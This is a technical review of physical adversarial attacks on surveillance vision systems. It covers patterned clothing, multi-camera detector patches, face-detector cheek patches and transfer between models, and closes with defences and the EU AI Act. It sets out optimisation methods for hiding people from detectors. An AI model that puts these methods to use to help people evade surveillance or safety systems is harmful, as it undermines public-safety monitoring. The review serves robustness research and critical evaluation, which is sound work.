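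## Patterned clothing and overlapping cameras

Unlike most of the attacks that create false pedestrians, a patterned shirt doesn't require access to the image data. Compared with the cardboard patch that Thys and colleagues filmed in 2019, it also leaves the wearer's hands free and can carry the pattern all the way round the body.

### What happens to a pattern on a body

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists several obstacles besides distance, angle and lighting. Printing loses fine detail, cloth bends with the body, and several cameras may film the same person from different sides.

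Attackers simulate some of these changes while searching for a pattern, as Thys and colleagues did with random angles, sizes and brightness. Averaging the loss over many simulated conditions favours a pattern that works fairly well in all of them rather than one that works perfectly in a single condition. But the search optimises the pattern only for the changes the attacker simulates.

A rough calculation shows how much turning matters. If the torso is a cylinder 30 cm across and the print on the chest is 24 cm wide, as in the TriPatch trials, the print appears 21.5 cm wide from the front. When the wearer turns by 90 degrees, half of the print is hidden and the other half appears only 4.5 cm wide. From behind, none of it is visible.

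Distance matters just as much. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 20 metres at a distance of ten metres, so the print is about 23 pixels wide. If the detector first shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the print is about eight pixels wide, and at 50 metres it is less than two. Video compression removes still more of the pattern, because it saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. Lighting had a smaller effect in the DISPATCH tests, where the printed patch worked in most frames under every lighting condition. However, those tests used only one, known detector.

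### From T-shirts to repeating tiles

In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented a T-shirt with a pattern meant to keep fooling person detectors as the cloth folded. According to Biometric Update's *researchers look for biometric systems blind spots*, the wearer walked straight towards a phone camera for five to ten seconds, alone or beside someone in ordinary clothes. The shirt fooled YOLOv2 63% of the time and Faster R-CNN 52% of the time.

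If these are shares of frames, YOLOv2 still found the wearer in more than a third of them. At ten frames per second, a five-second walk would produce about 18 detections. Tracking software with a 30-frame memory, like that in the *TrackFlood* tests, could probably keep track of the wearer through most of the gaps between detections.

Designers began to cover the whole garment with a repeating tile to deal with views from the side and behind. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes this as the main approach in adversarial fashion, because the pattern survives when the fabric is cut and is visible to the camera whichever part of the garment faces it.

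If the tile repeats every 20 cm, any flat area of visible cloth at least 20 cm wide and high contains every part of it. The visible area rarely begins at the tile's corner, so the attacker also has to optimise the tile for random starting points. Repetition keeps the pattern visible when a camera can't see one side of the wearer, but it doesn't help at a distance, where each tile still shrinks to a few pixels.

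Comparing garments fairly is difficult because nobody can walk past a camera in exactly the same way twice. *PADetBench* (2024) avoids this problem by simulating the scene, so the pose, light and camera can stay constant while only the pattern changes. It reports more than 8,000 evaluations covering 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. The results apply to real cloth only as far as the simulation reproduces real folds and cameras.

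### Simon Weckert's Digital Camouflage

Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert. Weckert's camera ran YOLO and drew a green box marked "PERSON" around Koebler. When Koebler held up a shirt printed with blurry green and pink shapes, the box disappeared. It came back when he took the shirt away and disappeared again when he held it back up.

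Weckert starts with a random pattern and checks YOLO's confidence score for detecting a person. He then rotates or flips parts of the pattern, changes the colours and checks the score again. He calls this gradient ascent, but the steps he describes sound more like trial and error, which requires only these scores and not the model's weights.

Koebler held the shirt in front of his body instead of wearing it, so the demonstration is closer to the 2019 cardboard patch than to a test of clothing. The repeated disappearance makes an accident unlikely, but nobody tested whether an ordinary shirt held in the same place, covering just as much of him, would have the same effect. Koebler gives no success rate and doesn't name the version of YOLO. The version matters because the patches of Bagley and colleagues worked far better on the smallest YOLOv5 than on the largest.

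Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, an underground station in Berlin. The police haven't said which software they use, and Weckert says he "cannot claim 100 percent" that the shirt works against the cameras. He claims only that it works on YOLO. He plans a new pattern for every new YOLO release, which suggests he doesn't expect the current one to last.

Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that clothing sold as protection from face recognition is mostly "security theater", since it lacks serious testing and a software update could defeat even a garment that had passed a test. A wearer cannot tell when this has happened, because the camera does not show whether it has detected anyone.

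### Bill Swearingen's patterns

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, automated the design of patterns. His project, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts. The model draws a pattern, runs detectors on it and changes the pattern if they still recognise what it covers. Fast Company Middle East reports a total of 31.7 million digital tests.

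Swearingen says the model has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*. This doesn't mean that one shirt defeats all 11. He told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once, which someone wearing one shirt past an unknown camera would need.

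hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two networks that match faces to identities. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* distinguishes person detection from face recognition in its introduction to an interview with Swearingen. A shirt that stops a person detector from detecting the body leaves the face visible to a separate face detector.

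The summary is also the main source of success rates for these patterns. One of the five person detectors is a version of YOLOv5 that the project extracted from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras. In simulations, garments covered entirely in the pattern hid the wearer from this version in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The rate was 90% against the ordinary small YOLOv5.

| Person detector | Simulated wearers missed |
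|---|---|
| YOLOv5 from camera firmware | 61.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 90% |
| YOLOv8n | not given |
| SSD with MobileNetV2 | not given |
| SSD with ResNet-34 | not given |

If the 240 cases were independent, chance alone would make the first figure uncertain by about six percentage points either way. How the two figures are related is more uncertain, because hamradio.my doesn't make clear whether the same pattern produced both or which detector served as the surrogate. Both could be white-box results, which would provide no evidence of transfer. But the gap does suggest that an attack's success against a public model can overstate its success against a modified version inside a camera.

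The project's method has two good features. It tests patterns on people whose pictures were not used in the search, which matters because the best of millions of patterns will always look good on the pictures used to select it. It also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same area and counts only the difference as the pattern's effect. However, the published summary gives no black-garment result for the 61.7% or the 90%, so both may include cases where any clothing of that size would have worked.

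The first public real-world test, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, used a car. Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. TechSpot does not report how many passes the car made, any comparison with an unwrapped or plainly wrapped car, or whether the camera belonged to a working police network. A car is also an easier surface than a shirt because its panels are rigid and large.

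Swearingen's claims about clothing are more modest. According to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), the wearer still appears on video, but systems "may struggle" to identify or track them. In *Project noRecognition* (2026), Paganini notes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train against them, which also prevents independent researchers from checking them.

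These reports do not describe any test of either man's clothing on an operating surveillance system. Weckert used his own camera, and the Flock test used a car.

### Projecting seven views onto one map

Many public places have more than one camera. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from each camera 63% of the time, as the 2020 T-shirt did with YOLOv2. If the errors of seven cameras were independent, all seven would miss the wearer at once only about 4% of the time (0.63⁷). Real errors aren't independent, since every camera records the same pattern, but one camera with a good view is enough to detect the wearer.

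Some systems combine the camera views before locating people. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked two of these systems, MVDet and MVDeTr, using Wildtrack, a dataset from seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard where people walk freely.

MVDet first runs a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each view to extract a grid of features. It then transfers the features to a shared map of the ground. This requires calibration data, which describe each camera's position, direction and lens. For a point (X, Y) on the ground, the matching pixel (u, v) in one view follows from

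s · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = H · (X, Y, 1)ᵀ

where H is a 3×3 matrix calculated from that camera's calibration and s is a scale factor that the system divides out. For every cell of the map, the system looks up the matching place in all seven views and stacks the features it finds there. Further layers turn the stack into a map of where people are standing. Someone whom a passer-by blocks in one view can still appear on the map through the other six.

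The projection is exact only for things on the ground. Take a camera three metres up and ten metres from a person with a print on the chest, 1.3 metres above the ground. The line of sight through the print reaches the ground at

10 × 3 / (3 − 1.3) = 17.6 metres

so the features from the print land 7.6 metres behind the person's feet. A camera on the opposite side puts them 7.6 metres away in the other direction. Only the features from the feet coincide. MVDeTr, the later system, adds a transformer that learns to deal with these distortions and to link clues from different views.

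### Single-view patches against the combined system

Tarchoun and colleagues began with two existing patches, Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch and a "naturalistic" patch designed to look like an ordinary picture. They pasted the patches onto people in one view, then two, and so on up to all seven. The damage to MVDet grew with the number of patched views but remained limited.

The table gives results with a patch on every person in every view. MODA, the usual score for these systems, is 1 minus the number of errors per person, counting missed people and false detections.

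| Patch | MVDet recall | MVDet MODA | MVDeTr recall | MVDeTr MODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 0.873 | 93.3% | 0.903 |
| 2019 patch | 82.6% | 0.783 | 92.9% | 0.903 |
| Naturalistic patch | 65.3% | 0.624 | 92.6% | 0.903 |
| Patch built on MVDet | 27.1% | 0.229 | 93.3% | 0.903 |

The 2019 patch had hidden 74% of people from YOLOv2. Here it lowered MVDet's recall by 11 percentage points and hardly affected MVDeTr. Tarchoun and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the sharing of information between views. The geometry above may also contribute, because the features from a chest print land in a different place for each camera. But the patches were made for other detectors, so ordinary failure to transfer could explain part of their weakness. Separating this from the effect of multiple views would require testing the same patches on a single-view detector with MVDet's backbone.

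### A patch built on all seven views

The stronger attack optimises one patch against the whole system. It starts with a grey square and places it on every person in all seven views. The attacker then runs MVDet and calculates

L = L_ground + ω × (average of L_single over the views)

L_ground is the distance between the predicted map and the true one. L_single measures how far the predicted head and foot positions in one view are from the true positions, and ω is the weight on L_single. The attacker wants to increase L, so each step computes the gradient of L with respect to every copy of the patch. Because the copies differ in size, the attack rescales the gradients to a common size, averages them and uses the result to update the patch. Averaging favours a pattern that works from all sides.

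With this patch, MVDet's recall fell from 93.2% to 27.1%. Tarchoun and colleagues report an attack success rate of 73%, which is the relative fall in MODA, not the share of people who disappeared. MVDet missed about 71% of the people it had found without the patch. False detections per person, calculated by subtracting MODA from recall, went from 0.06 without the patch to 0.04 with it, so the attack works by hiding people.

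The attacker needs access that an insider might have but a passer-by wouldn't. The search requires MVDet's weights rather than just a public copy of YOLO, along with pictures from all seven cameras and the true positions of the people. It also requires calibration data or annotations, because the attack places the patch directly in two views and uses geometry to transfer it to the others.

The test also favours the attacker in other ways. Every person in the courtyard carries the patch, and Tarchoun and colleagues didn't report what happens when only one does. They added the patches to the image files, so the test leaves out folds in the cloth and detail lost in printing. They don't say whether they optimised and tested the patch on different frames, and they report no final comparison with a grey or random patch. The 2019 patch, which left recall at 82.6%, can serve as that comparison if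 it covered a similar area. In that case, most of the effect probably comes from the optimised pattern.

The patch built on MVDet had no effect on MVDeTr. Both systems use a ResNet-18 and the same kind of projection, so sharing a design for the early stages wasn't enough for the attack to transfer. Tarchoun and colleagues attribute the failure to MVDeTr's transformer, but the title of the original MVDeTr paper also mentions a new kind of data augmentation, so different training could matter too. The MODA values also call for some caution because they are identical to three decimal places in all four conditions, although recall varied slightly.

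Tarchoun and colleagues then built a patch using MVDeTr itself, adding a loss meant to scatter the transformer's attention across irrelevant parts of the views. The patch lowered MODA by 63% and recall by 46%. If these are relative falls, as with MVDet, MVDeTr still found about half of the people, and its false detections rose from about 0.03 to 0.17 per person. The attack shows that someone with the weights can disrupt the combined system, but it isn't evidence about clothing, because it places one patch in each view instead of one on each person.

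### Face patches on phones and a surveillance camera

The best evidence that a printed pattern can fool closed commercial software comes from face detection. In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used three public face detectors to design patches for people's cheeks. Their method averages the detectors' Grad-CAM attention maps and changes the patch until attention spreads evenly over the picture instead of concentrating on the face. They tested the patches on 17 volunteers with the camera software on four phones and a laptop, two phone apps and a commercial surveillance camera, without access to any of the models. In the published examples, the devices found faces with no patch and with random patches but missed them with the optimised ones. The random patches serve as a proper control, so the pattern must matter. However, the paper shows the device results as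 example photographs, without success rates.

The measured rates come from research models. With two face detectors that hadn't served as surrogates, the patches succeeded in up to 97.5% of 200 photographs at 60 cm. At that distance, using two surrogates instead of one improved success by 40%, and a third added another 12%. In video tests with one detector, the share of frames without a detection fell as the distance grew:

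| Distance | Frames | Frames with no face detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 575 | 99.5% |
| 60 cm | 645 | 98.3% |
| 90 cm | 352 | 94.6% |

These distances suit a phone or an entrance terminal, not a camera above a street. The tests also concern faces, so a pedestrian detector could still count the wearer's body. The surveillance camera measures visitors' temperatures, and its infrared sensor stopped working when no face was detected. At a staffed entrance, the missing temperature reading would draw attention to the visitor.

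## How separately trained models respond to the same perturbation

The cheek patches worked on closed commercial devices, but the patch built on MVDet had no effect on the closely related MVDeTr. How well attacks transfer between models varies this much throughout the research on crowd counters and pedestrian detectors.

### The attacks side by side

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a clothing pattern for cameras that look down on people and tested it in conditions closer to real surveillance than those of most attacks. They filmed printed garments with a commercial surveillance camera, mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors, and report that the pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv5 74.8% of the time.

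The table compares this attack with the main earlier ones. Each row uses either one surrogate or one perturbation built jointly on several. Numbers in brackets are for clean images. CrowdGen is the generator that Anisha and colleagues trained to lower counts. The figures for the 2019 cardboard patch come from tests by Bagley and colleagues. For the TriPatch row, we assume that the columns of its results are the targets.

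| Attack | Goal | Surrogate | Result on surrogate | Strongest effect on another model | Weakest effect on another model | Control perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign noise | change the density map | CAN | MAE 65 (4) | not tested | not tested | none |
| APAM | raise the count | CSRNet, CAN, DA-Net | average MAE 235 (67) | MCNN, 151 (110) | CMTL, 137 (101) | random patches, in the supplement only |
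| PAP | raise the count | CSRNet | MAE 568 (67) | BL, 388 (62) | SASNet, 56 (53) | none |
| CrowdGen | lower the count | SASNet | MAE 301 (37) | P2PNet, 420 (46) | HMoDE, 250 (75) | none |
| Cardboard patch | hide people | YOLOv2 | AP 25% | YOLOv5s, 33% | YOLOv5x, 81% | noise |
| TriPatch | hide people | YOLOv5 | mAP 6% | YOLOv2, 0.3% | Faster R-CNN, 32% | none |
| AdvSerial | hide people | YOLOv2 | 90% missed | Faster R-CNN, 79% missed | YOLOv12n, 8% missed | white, grey and noise |
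| MVDet patch | hide people | MVDet | recall 27% (93%) | MVDeTr, 93% (93%) | only one tested | none |
| Phantom Sponges | add false cars | YOLOv5s | 19,200 candidates (80) | YOLOv3, 10 | YOLOv4, 5 | noise, on the surrogate only |

The controls in AdvSerial are the most useful in the table because they cover two detectors. White, grey and random-noise patterns with the same area as the adversarial pattern made YOLOv2 miss 13% to 17% of people and Faster R-CNN miss about 6%, so nearly all of the attack's effect comes from its optimised pattern.

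The 79% for Faster R-CNN is doubtful, though. Huang, Ren and colleagues state that they built every patch in that comparison on YOLOv2, but elsewhere they report that patches built on YOLO models hid only 4% to 30% of people from Faster R-CNN. The higher figure would make sense if they had built that patch on Faster R-CNN. Excluding that figure, the strongest transfer in this row is to YOLOv8n, which missed 36%.

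### Transfer in one direction only

Patches can transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. PAP's patches, for instance, transfer much better from CSRNet to BL than from BL to CSRNet. In the AdvSerial tests, patches built on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, hid 74% to 75% of people from the YOLO models, while patches built on YOLO models hid between 16% and 62% from D-DETR.

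Huang, Ren and colleagues attribute this one-way transfer to differences in the detectors' output stages and training objectives. But it can arise without any special relation between the two models. If attacks built on D-DETR transfer well to every target, and the YOLO models are easy to fool with attacks built on any surrogate, transfer from D-DETR to YOLO will be stronger than transfer the other way.

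### Separating strong surrogates from fragile targets

A full transfer table makes it possible to check this. In the invented example below, an attacker builds a perturbation on each of three surrogates and tests it on three other models. Each number is the increase in counting error over the clean error.

| Surrogate | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 300 | 140 |
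| B | 30 | 110 | 310 | 150 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 290 | 130 |
| Column average | 20 | 100 | 300 | 140 |

Changing the surrogate while keeping the same target (moving down a column) changes the result by only 20, whereas changing the target (moving along a row) changes it by 280. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the target. Surrogate B is slightly stronger than the others, target Z is fragile, and target X is resistant.

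Each entry here equals its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For B and Y, that is 150 + 100 − 140 = 110. An entry of 200 in that cell would need another explanation, such as a shared backbone, because B's effect on the other targets and Y's response to the other surrogates are both ordinary.

The same comparison works on the published ShanghaiTech A tables, after excluding the white-box results and subtracting each target's clean error. The middle column below gives the gap between the strongest and weakest surrogate for the same target, averaged over targets. The last column gives the gap between the most and least affected target for the same surrogate, averaged over surrogates.

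| Results | Gap between surrogates | Gap between targets |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 263 | 305 |
| CrowdGen, all seven surrogates | 108 | 177 |
| CrowdGen, without P2PNet and APGCC as surrogates | 12 | 191 |

The figures show that CrowdGen's effect depends mainly on the target model. Perturbations from FIDTM and PET do slightly more damage than those from HMoDE, which Anisha and colleagues call the strongest surrogate because its transfer ratios are the highest.

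PAP's results depend on both the surrogate and the target. No surrogate is best overall, since DM-Count's patch does the most damage to BL and CAN's patch does the most to CSRNet. Guessing the target's design therefore helps an attacker a lot with PAP but very little with CrowdGen.

### Models that always fail and models that resist

Some target models fail under nearly any perturbation from a given attack method. YOLOv2, the clearest example, failed under every TriPatch patch, and an AdvSerial patch built on YOLOv5 kept it from detecting 87% of people.

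A network that resists perturbations made on other networks under one attack may not resist them under another. PAP's small patches, built to raise counts on other networks, increased SASNet's error on ShanghaiTech A by no more than 4. Under CrowdGen, every perturbation from another network increased SASNet's error by at least 230. The two attacks differ in almost every way, including the goal, the size of the perturbation and the area it covers.

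For image classifiers, the result also depends on the attack method, even when the surrogate, the target and the size of the perturbation stay fixed. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used many methods to build perturbations on ResNet-50, with a limit of 16/255, and tested them on other classifiers. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got wrong. ViT is a transformer, and the last classifier was adversarially trained.

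| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49 | 55 | 12 | 40 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 37 | 8 | 40 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 58 | 15 | 41 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 85 | 46 | 50 |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled white-box success but weakened transfer to VGG-16, a usual sign of overfitting. Adding momentum raised transfer above the one-step level, which supports Wu and colleagues' claim that momentum helps a perturbation work on more networks. GRA, which also uses gradients from images near the current one, had the lowest white-box success of the three ten-step methods and by far the strongest transfer.

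The success rates in the last column are nearly the same for every attack method. The adversarially trained classifier may fail under any attack, or it may misclassify close to 40% of these images even without one. Because the success rate counts every wrong answer, these results are evidence of fragility only if the classifier's error rate on unperturbed images is low.

### When one count rises and another falls

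The shopping-mall patch is the clearest example of one perturbation causing opposite errors, but the evidence is a single pair of photographs per network. *Phantom Sponges* reports a similar result for detectors, where the perturbation made one detect false objects and two others miss real ones.

Where transfer is strong, the errors mostly go the way the attacker intended. Liu and colleagues measured this for PAP by comparing each target's count with and without the patch, using the best surrogate for each target. They report that in about 80% of pictures, almost all targets overcounted by more than 100 people. SASNet must be an exception, because its average error barely rose.

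Opposite errors may therefore be a risk mainly when transfer is weak. The published tables give only the MAE, so they can't show whether this is true. Reporting the average signed change in the count for each pair of models would settle the question without further experiments.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give an explanation that covers all three patterns. Suppose the attacker makes a small change of overall size ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's count fastest. The target's count then changes by about

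ΔC ≈ ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ

where g_T is the target's gradient, ‖g_T‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the gradients of target and surrogate. They derived this for a classifier's loss, but the same calculation works for a count.

In an invented example, a picture has two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), and a change of size 1 along that gradient raises the surrogate's count by 5. The table shows the effect of the same change on three target models whose gradients also have length 5.

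| Target's gradient | cos θ | Change in target's count |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | +4.8 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | −4 |

The three target models are equally sensitive to changes in the picture, but the same perturbation raises one model's count, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged.

The length of the target's gradient measures how fragile the target is, so it affects that target's whole column in a transfer table. The angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients depends on both models. Demontis and colleagues found a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training run to another. If it varies a lot, the attacker tends to find a perturbation that fits the peculiarities of that particular surrogate.

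The formula, like the earlier estimate for faint noise, holds only for small changes, so it may be far off for patches. None of the counting studies in the comparison seems to have measured the angles between the networks' gradients, so this explanation remains untested for crowd counters.

### Shared features

Gradients might line up because networks learn the same patterns from their training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit are useful for classification. They slightly changed pictures so that a classifier would assign them the wrong class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then labelled the pictures with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered pictures far better than chance.

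The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people don't notice them. Because these patterns are useful, any network trained on similar pictures can learn them, and a perturbation that changes them can fool all such networks. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the more a network design learned from pictures altered using another network, the more easily that other network's perturbations tended to fool it.

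If this explanation holds for crowd counters, attacks should transfer less well when the surrogate and target were trained on different photographs. PAP's patches did lose some of their effect when the surrogate was trained on one ShanghaiTech dataset and the target on the other.

### Shared backbones

Two counters that start from the same pretrained backbone share many features before either is trained on crowd images. Anisha and colleagues built CrowdGen on this assumption, citing earlier work which found that a detector's backbone affects its robustness more than the parts added for detection do.

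Some evidence from classifiers suggests that perturbations transfer better between networks that share a backbone. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested five ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their training settings. Perturbations built on one network lowered the accuracy of the other four by 39 to 56 percentage points and reproduced 82% to 91% of the errors they had caused on the first. Transfer to four transformers was much weaker. But networks of the same design share more than a backbone, so this test can't isolate the backbone's contribution.

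A shared backbone may make an attack more likely to transfer between crowd counters or between pedestrian detectors, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. PAP transfers well from BL to DM-Count, which use the same backbone, but barely transfers from CSRNet to SASNet, although both use VGG-16. The MVDet patch failed on MVDeTr despite a shared backbone, while CrowdGen transfers well from FIDTM even though the backbones differ.

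### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) suggests that adversarial training, a common defence, can produce better surrogates. The study used 36 image-classifier designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Its main transfer test used small versions of four designs as surrogates and eight larger models as targets, again with both kinds of training. The test perturbed 2,000 pictures, with a limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

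| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 64% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 27% | 13% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes each model safer against direct attack but creates a weakness that many models share. They emphasise the 13% figure, but part of the difference between 13% and 27% arises because adversarially trained targets have lower clean accuracy. Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates lower the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 percentage points from the clean level.

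The advantage over ordinary surrogates is 35 points against adversarially trained targets and appears in all 32 pairs of surrogate and target. Against ordinary targets, it is only six points and appears in 27 of 32 pairs. Four of the five exceptions involve closely related designs, such as a small and a large transformer. An attacker who knows the target's design would therefore often do as well or better with an ordinary surrogate of a related design.

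The test was also hard for the defended models because the attack used changes eight times as large as the 2/255 maximum in their training. Models trained against larger changes might better resist attacks crafted on each other and on ordinary surrogates.

Awad and colleagues explain the result with maps of the pixels that most influence a classifier. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Networks of different designs are more likely to share a reliance on heads and legs than on fine texture, so changes to those parts should fool more of them. The maps are consistent with the explanation based on shared features, but they cover only a few networks and do not prove it.

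The result may carry over to crowd counting, because many counters use backbones from classifiers trained on the same ImageNet data. Nobody seems to have tested this, and none of the counting attacks in the comparison used an adversarially trained surrogate. The attacks also have different goals. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label at all, while an attacker who wants to fake an overcrowded square must push the count up, and errors in different parts of the image can cancel out. The classifier study also used faint noise over the whole image, so it provides little evidence about printed patches.

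### Reading a transfer result

White-box tests estimate the worst case, which matters to operators because weights can leak and many systems run public models. The estimate can be too low, because it reflects only the worst error that one attack method achieved. Several transferred CrowdGen perturbations, for example, did more damage to P2PNet than the white-box attack did.

Transfer tests measure the threat from an attacker who doesn't have the target model. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, distinguish transfer between models, datasets and tasks. Someone attacking an unknown camera usually faces both a different model and different training data, but most published tables report only transfer between models. Transfer tests are also easy to confuse with white-box tests, in which the attacker has the model. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing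 about the target's design or training data, yet they compare TriPatch with earlier attacks using white-box figures.

Failed transfer from a few surrogates doesn't show that a model is safe. Even if 45% of the surrogates an attacker might use would succeed, an evaluator who picked five at random would see all five fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Published surrogates aren't a random sample, since researchers tend to reuse the same few public networks. The results for SASNet and for the ResNet-50 perturbations also show that a different attack method can succeed where the first one failed.

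Reporting only the best surrogate overstates how well an attack typically transfers. With the best of five surrogates for each target, PAP raised the six counters' errors by 266 on average. With a surrogate chosen at random, the expected increase is 94. An attacker could also put up several posters made with different surrogates, but no study in the comparison tested whether their effects add up or interfere.

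The transfer ratio becomes more informative after subtracting the error under a control perturbation from both models:

(attack error on target − control error on target) / (attack error on surrogate − control error on surrogate)

If a study reports no control, the clean errors can be used instead. For APAM's joint patch and MCNN, this correction lowers the ratio from 0.64 to 41/168, or 0.24. For CrowdGen's perturbation, transferred from HMoDE to P2PNet, it raises the ratio from 1.69 to 2.15, because HMoDE's clean error of 75 is a large part of its error under attack.

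For detectors, the success rate also depends on how closely a box has to match the person. In the AdvSerial tests, a plain white control pattern counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 17% of cases when the required overlap was 0.5 and in 99% when it was 0.9. It hardly hid anyone, but it shifted the boxes enough to fail the stricter test. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the control's rate at the same overlap.

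### Running two different models

An operator could run two counters and raise an alarm when their counts differ widely. In the shopping mall, this would have worked for most pairs, such as CAN and MCNN, whose counts were 379 and zero. It would have failed for MCNN and CMTL, because both counts indicated a nearly empty mall.

CrowdGen is harder to detect by comparing counters because it pushes all their counts in the same direction. Under the perturbation built on SASNet, the average errors of P2PNet and APGCC are 420 and 398. If nearly all of these errors are undercounts, the two counts differ by about 22 people on average, which is less than the counters' ordinary errors of 46 and 57. An alarm set to ignore ordinary disagreement would probably not go off, even though both counters missed most of the crowd.

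Averaging the two counts is a poor defence. In the mall, the average of CAN and MCNN would have been 190 people instead of about 30. Pedestrian detectors can be combined more effectively, because the system can report everyone whom at least one detector finds. If the AdvSerial pattern hides 90% of people from YOLOv2 but only 8% from YOLOv12n, the combined system misses at most 8%. However, it also reports false detections from either detector. Reporting only people found by both detectors reduces false detections but misses more people, so the operator has to decide which error is worse.

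An attacker who expects to face two models can optimize one perturbation against both. Zhu and colleagues do this with two detectors, adjusting the weight given to each throughout the search. A joint perturbation is weaker than one made for a single model, but perhaps not by much. APAM's joint patch for three crowd counters caused between 78% and 87% of the error that a separate patch caused on each one. The attacker needs both models or good surrogates for them, so two private models of different designs are harder to attack than two public ones.

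A second system that works differently may help more than a second counter or detector. In tests by Liu, Salzmann and Fua, checking estimated depth located altered pixels much better than comparing several networks did. Huang, Ren and colleagues also tested their pattern on tracking software. It raised the disruption rate from 8% to 89% for ByteTrack, which relies on a detector in every frame, but only from 5% to 6% for SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching their appearance from frame to frame. A tracker like SiamRPN++ can't replace a detector, though, because something else has to find the person first.

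### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples. It doesn't set a maximum error under attack or prescribe a transfer test.

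An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Whether a counter or pedestrian detector is covered depends on its purpose. The list includes remote biometric identification, certain police uses and safety components in road traffic management. A network used only to count a shop's visitors is probably not covered, but the same network could be covered as a safety component of a traffic control system.
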